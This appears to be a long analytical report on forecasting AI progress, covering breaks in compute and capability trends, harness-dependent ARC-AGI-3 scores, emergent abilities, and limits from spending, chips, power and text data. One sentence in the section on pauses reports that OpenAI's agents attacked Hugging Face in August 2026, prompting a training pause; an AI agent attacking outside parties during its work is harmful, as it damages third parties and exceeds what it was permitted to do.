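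| Years from the bend | Joined lines | Smooth curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | −16.0 | −15.1 |
| −1 | −8.0 | −8.9 |
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 15.0 | 14.1 |
| 2 | 30.0 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 45.0 | 51.1 |
| 4 | 60.0 | 74.9 |

Over the four years of data, the two never differ by more than 0.9 points, which is less than the error in most individual ECI scores. Two years after the data end, they differ by 15 points. Either can be used to check whether progress has sped up, but a forecaster has to choose between them because their predictions differ so much.

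A hindcast can help with the choice, and it needs no formal penalty for extra parameters because an overly flexible curve tends to predict the hidden data badly.

### Training compute in 2010 and 2015

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known breaks in training compute trends. It divides 123 milestone models into three groups and fits a separate line to each.

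| Period | Models in the fit | Doubling time | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1952 to 2010 | 19, all sizes | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 |
| 2010 to 2022 | 72, regular scale | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 |
| September 2015 to 2022 | 16, large scale | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 |

The break around 2010 is a change in slope without a visible jump. The intervals for the slope before and after it are far apart, so the change is hard to doubt, but its date is imprecise. Starting the second period in 2012 instead of 2010 moves the doubling time only from 5.6 to 5.7 months when the fit includes models of every size. Sevilla and colleagues chose 2010 on historical grounds, because researchers were already training large networks on graphics chips by then and some deep networks already beat their rivals. People often date the deep-learning era from AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012.

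The 2015 break is much less certain. It is a second trend line that starts with AlphaGo and runs roughly a hundred times above the first, which ordinary models continue to follow. Sevilla and colleagues picked out the large models by eye, then found that a cut-off of 0.76 standard deviations above the average (in logarithms) for models of about the same date reproduced their choice. In a normal distribution, 22 per cent of values lie above that cut-off. Between 2016 and 2022, 19 of 79 models did, or 24 per cent (own arithmetic). The cut-off would therefore have produced a group of about this size even if the large models were just the upper end of a single distribution. Sevilla and colleagues write that they are not confident in the distinction.

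Very large models can distort a single trend line fitted to all the data, whether or not they form a separate group. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, found in 2018 that compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. In 2021, Alex Lyzhov found a doubling time of more than two years for 2018 to 2020. Sevilla and colleagues attribute both results to small samples and to assuming a single trend. When the large models arrived, growth appeared to surge and then stall.

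The large-scale trend line also proved a poor forecast. It was at about 8 × 10²³ FLOP in early 2022, and with a doubling time of 9.9 months it reaches 1.4 × 10²⁵ by July 2025. Grok 4, released that month, used about 36 times as much (own arithmetic). Some gap is normal, because Grok 4 set a record and the line runs through the middle of its group, but even the fast end of the interval gives only 3 × 10²⁵. Sevilla and colleagues had warned that the slower growth of the large models might be noise, which now seems likely.

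### Reasoning models in 2024

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested the 2024 break with hindcasts on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of maths benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark. It compared a straight line, a line that could bend at one date, a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five smooth curves that bend upwards. The most extreme of the five was a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. The first cut-off ranged from January 2024 for the time horizon to January 2025 for WeirdML, and the main comparison used prediction errors over the six months after each cut-off. Epoch AI also checked whether removing observations changed which curve performed best.

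On the first three measures, Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up. Across these three, the separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models start with a one-off jump and then improve two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. These conclusions held when Epoch AI selected the data differently, such as by using only the main numbered releases of three large developers. But several smooth curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine an exact growth rate.

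WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted it best. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which is unlike the work that developers have recently trained models to do. The series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an analysis of it could easily miss a real break.

The pair of lines had an advantage that was unavailable to forecasters in early 2024, because it depends on a category of model that was not yet public. The category also combines several changes. Within a few months, developers began to use more inference compute, do more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with a reward), and have models write out their reasoning, so the timing can't show which of these changes caused the break.

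Agreement between the measures is weaker evidence of a speed-up than it seems. *General capability*, a forum post about the scales used for AI, suggests that a shared measurement fault may explain the speed-up in both the ECI and the time horizon. WeirdML, whose tasks are unlike the usual ones, shows no acceleration, which is some evidence for this view. But a real speed-up limited to the skills that developers train for would produce the same pattern.

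Epoch AI's data up to September 2026 give a rough measure of the jump. On 12 September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, the line for reasoning models is at 137.3 ECI points, 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models at 132.6. Because the line for reasoning models is steeper, the gap grows to 8.3 points by the end of February 2025 (own arithmetic).

These two lines also explain why the earlier test put the break in April 2024, five months before any reasoning model was available. That test used joined lines, which can't jump to a higher level and so have to bend upwards before the jump. The two separate lines cross in early February 2024 when extended backwards (own arithmetic). The April date is therefore poor evidence that progress sped up before reasoning models.

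Even a large break is hard to detect when it happens. The first two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, scored 135.8 and 136.6. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for the next non-reasoning record at that date runs from about 127 to 138, so both scores were compatible with the old trend. The first score above the interval was o1's 142.7, three months later.

### Jumps in years of progress

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, measures the size of a jump in years, so that a jump in ECI points can be compared with one in aeroplanes or explosives. It divides the progress above what the old trend predicted by the old yearly rate.

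Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 in June 2024, and o1-preview scored 135.8 twelve weeks later. At the old rate of 6 points a year, that gain would have taken about a year, almost nine months longer than it did (own arithmetic). Across the 90 per cent interval for o1-preview's score, the whole gain would have taken between four months and a year and a half at the old rate.

This is tiny by the standards of the historical study. AI Impacts counted only jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and called those of at least a hundred years large. It called a jump robust if it judged the earlier trend clear enough to show that the new point departed from it. The study covered 38 trends from 21 case studies.

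| | At least 10 years | At least 100 years | At least 100 years and robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jumps | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Events behind them | 63 | 29 | 10 |

Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per unit weight of explosive, and the transatlantic telegraph cable of 1858 was about 2,000 years ahead of the trend in message speed. Of the 63 events, five more were smaller but robust jumps, according to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history*, and for the remaining 48 the earlier trend was too unclear to tell whether the jump was robust. On average, the researchers found one large, robust jump per thousand years of each trend. They looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the frequencies they found are a loose upper limit for technology in general.

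Neither of the two AI trends in the study had a jump equal to ten years of progress at the previous rate. One trend was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, and the other was the error rate in image recognition when AlexNet appeared. The image-recognition result is weak evidence because it compares AlexNet with only two earlier years of the same competition.

A threshold in years works better for slow technologies than for fast ones, because an enormous change in a fast technology can fall short of it. If training compute grows 5x a year, a ten-year jump is about a ten-million-fold increase. The hundredfold gap between large and ordinary models around 2015 is worth 3.2 years at the growth rate of 2010 to 2022. At the rate before 2010, it would be worth 11.8 years and would pass the ten-year threshold (own arithmetic). The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the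 previous trend because the record for the tallest structure had risen so slowly before it.

The number of breaks found also depends on the curve fitted to past data. For the Royal Navy's largest ships, AI Impacts found eleven jumps of at least ten years' progress in tonnage and six in displacement when it used its usual linear or exponential trends, but none in either when it used a hyperbola.

Some historical jumps also came with a change in slope, as in 2024. In 1987 a new material raised the record temperature for superconductivity by the equivalent of 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41.

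### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent on the same games with another. A harness is the software that connects the model to the game and controls what it can remember between moves. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations.

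| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

A chart that switched from one harness to the other would show a jump even if the model stayed the same. News outlets widely compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that its own launch coverage made this comparison. On the Standard harness alone, the score rises from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large gain for models released two months apart.

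The harness accounts for 40 per cent of the apparent rise when measured in percentage points, but 68 per cent when measured in log-odds, which many capability indices are based on (own arithmetic).

Statistical offices often join an old price index to a new one by measuring the same period both ways and shifting one series to meet the other. This works only if the two methods differ by the same amount for every product. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games after the company turned on similar memory features. Its log-odds rose by 1.4, while Astra's rose by 6.4 (own arithmetic). The games and the software differed somewhat, but the two gains are much too far apart for a single correction. Keeping two series, as ARC Prize now does, is safer. The Standard harness tests every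 developer's model under the same conditions, while the adapter is a better guide to what a customer can get from the product.

### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

Researchers have also reported breaks in individual abilities as models grow. In 2022 Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and it appears suddenly beyond some size or amount of compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and specialised coding tasks as examples. If such abilities appear without warning, a smooth growth model will not predict them.

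Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that most of the suddenness comes from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, the model has the same chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, and the answer gets credit only if all ten are right (own arithmetic).

| Each token right | All ten right |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
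| 99% | 90.4% |

The model improves steadily down the first column, but an examiner who saw only the second column would report almost no ability and then a sudden rise. A pass mark makes the rise even sharper. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a hidden score that rises with the logarithm of scale. The pass–fail result switches from 0 to 1 when the score crosses the mark, although the score never jumps.

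Some sudden changes still appear under smoother measures, though. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues scored partly trained models on two multiple-choice exams using accuracy, the probability given to the right answer, and the squared error of the predicted probabilities. On all three measures, performance improved sharply only after pre-training loss had fallen below a certain value. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same time.

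Chance can also put two training runs of the same size on opposite sides of a break. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models to add numbers and varied the random seed, which sets the starting point of training. The results fell into two clusters, even on a continuous measure, each model's worst loss on any token.

Both sides are probably right about different tasks. A modeller who sees a sudden rise should first plot a continuous score and look for a break in the model only if the rise remains. All-or-nothing scoring is a poor explanation for the 2024 break, because the equation behind the ECI already allows for an S-shaped rise on each benchmark.

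A jump that disappears under a continuous score can still matter to users. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute is also about what a score implies about mastery of the task. A ten-digit sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one bad line may not run. The natural way to represent this in a growth model is to have capability grow smoothly and put a threshold in the equation that converts capability into economic value.

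### Building breaks into a model

The simplest way to model a break is to give each regime its own level and slope. This describes the past well but leaves little data for each regime. Epoch AI's two ECI lines are fitted to 10 non-reasoning and 13 reasoning models. Other parameters may also have changed at the break. For example, the within-family estimate of how capability responds to compute comes entirely from LLaMA models released before reasoning models existed.

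A model can also include random breaks. Suppose capability rises 14 points a year, and at the start of each year there is a 20 per cent chance that the rate drops to 6 for good. After three years, there is a 51 per cent chance that no break has occurred and capability has risen 42 points. There is a 13 per cent chance of a 34-point rise, a 16 per cent chance of a 26-point rise and a 20 per cent chance of an 18-point rise, depending on whether the rate dropped in the third, second or first year (own arithmetic).

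| When the rate drops | Probability | Total rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Year 1 | 20% | 18 points |
| Year 2 | 16% | 26 points |
| Year 3 | 13% | 34 points |
| Not within three years | 51% | 42 points |

The most likely rise is still 42 points, but the average is about 34. A fuller version would also include speed-ups. The 20 per cent is hard to choose because the ECI trend has had only one clear break in the three and a half years since GPT-4. If breaks arrive at random at a constant rate, a 95 per cent interval for that rate runs from one break every 140 years to about three every two years (own arithmetic). Any value in that range is an assumption, so the modeller should show how the forecast changes with it.

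Forecasters who don't want to model breaks can at least widen their intervals. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for a new ECI record on 1 January 2027 runs from 166.2 to 176.4. It accounts for errors in the scores and scatter around the trend line, but not for a change in the trend itself. If the trend had slowed to its pre-2024 rate at the start of September 2026, it would reach about 167.4 by that January (own arithmetic), still inside the interval. The slowdown could therefore go unnoticed for months, while forecasts for later years became increasingly inaccurate.

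A fitted break doesn't help to date the next one, because the method compares the data on both sides of a break and so needs observations from after it. The breaks of 2010, 2015 and 2024 affected different series and had different causes, so they don't form a cycle. A forecast of the next break would need a cause that is measurable beforehand. *METR Time Horizons* suggests one for the present trend. It predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending and developers can no longer scale it up so quickly.

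## Forecasting when the growth of an input will slow

Some slowdowns are foreseeable, because an input that grows several-fold a year must eventually meet a limit. A forecaster can:

1. Extend the trend in each input until it reaches a limit.
2. Find the limit that binds first, and work out how fast the input can grow after that.
3. Run the growth model with the slower rate.

For the first step,

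years left = ln(limit ÷ current level) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

An input that grows 3.5x a year and has room for another 100-fold increase would reach its limit in 3.7 years. If the true limit is ten times higher, it would take 5.5 years. A tenfold error in the limit therefore changes the forecast date by less than two years.

### Training costs and GDP

Training costs that rise 3.5x a year grow about 525-fold in five years. Developers don't publish the cost of single runs, so a forecast must start from their total bills. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing as $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Final training runs took about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so they cost at most $0.68 billion, and probably less because the bill also covers serving customers. The table compares each figure, after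 five years of growth at 3.5x a year, with the $30 trillion that The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* gives for the US economy (own arithmetic).

| Starting figure | Amount | Five years later | Share of US GDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's final training runs, 2024 | $0.68 billion | $357 billion | 1.2% |
| OpenAI's whole compute bill, 2024 | $6.8 billion | $3.6 trillion | 12% |
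| The same, 2025 | $16.3 billion | $8.6 trillion | 29% |
| The same, planned for 2026 | $50 billion | $26 trillion | 88% |

The last three rows apply the growth rate of training costs to a broader category of spending, which grew 2.4x in 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025.

Epoch AI reports that the annualised revenue of Anthropic, one of the two leading developers, was approaching $45 billion in May 2026. The $357 billion is about eight times that. Revenue across AI companies has been growing about 3x a year, so it could keep up with costs for a while. But if Anthropic's revenue tripled every year for five years, it would reach $11 trillion, over a third of the US economy, and so revenue would run into the same limit as costs.

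The whole industry is closer to that limit than any one company. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year. That is almost 1 per cent of world output, and it takes most of the operating profit of the cloud companies leading the build-out. For computing power to keep growing 4x a year while chip performance per dollar improves 1.49x a year, spending has to grow 2.7x a year. From $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $19 trillion in 2030, nearly a fifth of world output. If spending instead kept growing at its recent rate of 70 per cent a year, it would reach $4.9 trillion (own arithmetic). Epoch AI considers the faster path feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

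*Running out of GDP: Straight lines to long timelines*, by the economist Basil Halperin, is about this limit. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Halperin, cite it for the argument that productivity may grow too slowly to pay for continued investment in AI research. They still listed it as forthcoming in September 2026, so outsiders can't yet check its numbers, but the basic arithmetic is simple. Once AI spending stops rising as a share of GDP, it can grow only as fast as GDP. If GDP grows 3 per cent and chips keep improving 1.49x each year, computing power grows about 1.5x a year.

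### Building time, chips and power

Even a developer with unlimited money has to wait for construction. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho, September 2025) estimates the wait at each scale of investment.

| What the developer needs | Investment | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
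| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Investors who are unsure of the returns will probably expand in steps, checking what each step earns before paying for the next. Edelman and Ho estimate that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, so each step takes longer than the last. They calculate that a company in OpenAI's position would have a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2035, rather than in 2030 as it would if the trend continued. They say the effect could be half as large. *GATE* makes faster expansion more expensive but doesn't explicitly include this delay. It implies that the best level of AI investment in 2025 was $25 trillion, which Edelman and Ho doubt.

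So far, OpenAI's spending has not slowed. Edelman and Ho started from growth of 2.2x a year, and the company's plan for 2026 implies 3.1x. At least one data centre is also being built faster than they expected. They expected Meta's Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, but according to Epoch AI's dashboard it will now reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Even so, growth in the size of the largest data centre will slow if Hyperion is the next record holder. The largest today has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, so the record would grow about 2.2x a year until January 2028 (own arithmetic), compared with 3.3x a year since August 2024.

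The supply of chips depends on several industries, and the bottleneck changes. In 2025 the bottlenecks were fast memory and advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, modelled such bottlenecks and predicted that the world's stock of chips would grow 2.25x a year, to 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027. The stock tripled in 2025. If chip sales keep growing 2.5x a year, it will reach nearly 140 million by December 2027 (own arithmetic).

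Electricity is probably a softer limit. Epoch AI finds that the power needed for the largest training runs more than doubles every year and is on course to reach several gigawatts by 2030. But servers account for 60 per cent of the cost of owning a one-gigawatt data centre. If all the other costs, including electricity, rose by 50 per cent, the total would rise by only 20 per cent (own arithmetic), so a developer can afford to pay a lot for power. It could also split a run between sites. Epoch AI has sketched a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites, though it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt data centres first.

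OpenAI's internal forecast is that its data centres will draw a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of the year, its capacity will grow 2.5x a year from the end of 2025, down from about 3x in each of the previous two years.

### Longer runs and larger shares

Frontier training runs can't keep lengthening by 1.4x a year. At that rate, run length would grow from three months to about a year in four years, and Epoch AI considers runs longer than that unlikely under current conditions.

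The best length of a run depends on how quickly computing power is growing. Suppose a developer wants the most computation by a fixed release date, and each run uses only the chips available when it starts. If available computing power grows by a factor *g* a year, a run of length L performs computation in proportion to L × g^(−L), which is highest when

L = 1 ÷ ln g

With growth of 3.6x a year, the best length for a training run is nine months. If algorithms also improve 3x a year and the developer can't adopt the improvements mid-run, the best length is five months. Run length would grow from three months to five in a year and a half. If growth fell to 1.5x a year, the best length would be about two and a half years (own arithmetic). A slowdown in chips would therefore make longer runs worthwhile, which would offset part of the slowdown for a time.

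Frontier developers are also taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates give OpenAI 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (90 per cent interval 1.25 to 2.19 million) and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Together they had about 18 per cent of the chips then running. Their combined compute had grown about fivefold in a year, while the world's stock tripled. At those rates, they would have half of the world's compute by the end of 2027 and all of it in the spring of 2029 (own arithmetic). The estimates for 2024 are rough, so the difference between the two growth rates is also uncertain. In an earlier illustration, Epoch AI assumed that the two companies' compute would grow 4x a year, which raised their share from 20 to about 80 per cent in five years.

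The next table shows what would happen to the growth of training compute if these limits took effect one after another.

| Limit reached | Growth of training compute per year |
| --- | --- |
| None | 5x |
| Runs stop getting longer | 3.6x |
| Developers' share of world compute also stops rising | 2.5x |
| AI spending also stops rising as a share of GDP | 1.5x |

The order could differ. A forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, compares hardware and reaches nearly the same growth rate as the second row. The system that OpenAI plans to have at Abilene, Texas, in 2026 is about 160 times as powerful as the one that trained GPT-4 in 2022, which is growth of 3.55x a year. The post forecasts that this growth will slow after 2028.

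None of these limits would stop progress outright. If spending on chips stayed flat, the stock of them would still grow for years, and new chips would keep improving.

### The stock of human text

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues, in *Will we run out of data?* (2024), estimated that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. They expected the largest training datasets to reach that size between 2026 and 2032. A dataset of 30 trillion tokens growing 2.5x a year would reach 300 trillion in two and a half years. It would reach the low end of the interval in 1.3 years and the high end in 3.8 (own arithmetic).

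Since then, developers have relied more on model-generated text and on reinforcement learning, which needs problems with checkable answers more than web pages. Cunningham and colleagues expect better filtering of web text to be a one-time gain. They think data for post-training may be easier to expand, partly because AI systems could help design the training tasks. It is unclear whether such data can replace human text in subjects without checkable answers. *Slowdown After 2028* still lists a shortage of natural text as one reason to expect slower progress.

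A shortage of text would be harder to see in the data than a shortage of chips. Developers could keep increasing training compute at the old rate, but each increase would improve the model less.

### From slower compute to later milestones

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, carry out the third step for METR's time horizon. Their model makes the time horizon depend on effective compute, and uses Jones's equation for algorithms with experimental compute as the only research input. Extra researchers, human or artificial, therefore can't speed up algorithmic progress, which excludes a self-sustaining acceleration through software alone. In steady growth, algorithmic efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute, in logarithms. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of research compute, then

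growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where γ is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute. Whitfill and colleagues argue that γ must be constant, because compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Halving the growth of compute would then halve the growth of the time horizon.

Two steady trends can't establish this on their own, so Whitfill and colleagues also looked at two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each built with one recipe. A single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation within families, and 95 per cent after an adjustment for models trained with an inefficient balance of data and parameters. The slope is 0.454, so ten times the compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. They don't consider this result decisive, because they inferred the Qwen horizons from other benchmarks,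 measured the Llama ones less carefully than METR usually does, and saw signs that the line flattens at the top.

Their scenario uses OpenAI's spending forecasts up to 2030, which the press reported in September 2025, and assumes that compute per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate. Compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI then reaches a one-month time horizon at 50 per cent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if the past trend continued. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay relative to the trend is seven years.

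In a variant where human researchers also contribute to algorithms, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50. In another, where the returns to compute diminish as the flattening suggests, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon rises from two years to seven.

### Why the delay depends on algorithms

In this model, slower compute growth slows progress through both smaller training runs and fewer experiments. If algorithms kept improving at their old rate, only the first effect would remain. In the example below, the time horizon doubles every seven months for two years, and then the logarithmic growth rate of compute halves. In one column, all algorithmic progress depends on compute. In the other, algorithms cause half of the growth in time horizons and don't slow down (own arithmetic).

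| Doublings needed | No slowdown | Algorithms depend on compute | Algorithms keep their pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2.3 years | 2.7 years | 2.4 years |
| 8 | 4.7 years | 7.3 years | 5.6 years |
| 12 | 7.0 years | 12.0 years | 8.7 years |

For the milestone 12 doublings away, the delay is five years in one case and less than two in the other. For the nearest milestone, it is a few months at most, because developers make nearly all of the progress it requires before compute slows. Whitfill and colleagues find longer delays at 80 per cent reliability because models have further to go, so more of the progress must come after compute slows.

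The truth is probably between the two columns, since many past gains depended on scale, but a shortage of compute would push developers to find ways to use less of it. Kwa and colleagues expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, though more investment in algorithms would partly offset this. They also thought that AI would automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours, and the assumption that only experimental compute matters would then no longer hold.

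Joel Becker has since become less worried about the delays in his model. In *Straight lines on graphs*, he says the assumption that compute limits all algorithmic progress may be too aggressive. He now leans towards thinking that AI will pass remarkable milestones before a compute slowdown matters.

METR's estimates make this plausible for some milestones. A working month is about 167 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, so a one-month horizon is 3.8 doublings away. Models would reach it in the middle of 2027 at four months per doubling, or in the spring of 2028 at seven. If 80% horizons are a fifth as long, they would reach one month in early 2028 or the autumn of 2029 (own arithmetic). Only the last of these dates is clearly after the slowdown in the scenario. However, the 12-hour estimate is very imprecise, with an interval 3.7 doublings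 wide, nearly as large as the gap between 12 hours and one month.

### Pauses and cancelled data centres

Governments, local opposition and the companies themselves can also slow an input, and these slowdowns can't be predicted from trends in the series. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

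A short pause would be very hard to detect in the data. If training compute grows 5x a year, a two-week delay leaves it 6 per cent below trend, far less than the error in most estimates of a single run's compute. A one-year delay would leave it 80 per cent below trend (own arithmetic).

American opposition to data centres has had a larger effect. Local resistance ended at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026, and cancellations over three years came to $85 billion, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite from *The Economist*. That is less than a tenth of one year's worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres, but modellers have no good way to predict whether the opposition will grow. The most practical course is to include a pause of a stated length as a scenario.

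### Limits that moved

Developers have got past several of the limits people forecast for AI. In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. They moved the date in a later version of their paper, partly because carefully filtered web pages turned out to work as well as curated text. When Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centres in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. Two years later the industry was spending about a seventh of that every year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release, in line with its earlier projection.

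These cases are good evidence against forecasting precise dates. They are weaker evidence that growth can continue at the same rate, because developers overcame many of the limits by spending more, which brings them closer to the limit on what they can spend. Developers also can't overcome every limit through substitution. A developer's share of the world's AI compute can't exceed 100 per cent, and investment can't exceed world output. If an input grows 5x a year, a limit ten times higher than forecasters now believe would allow only another 17 months of growth.
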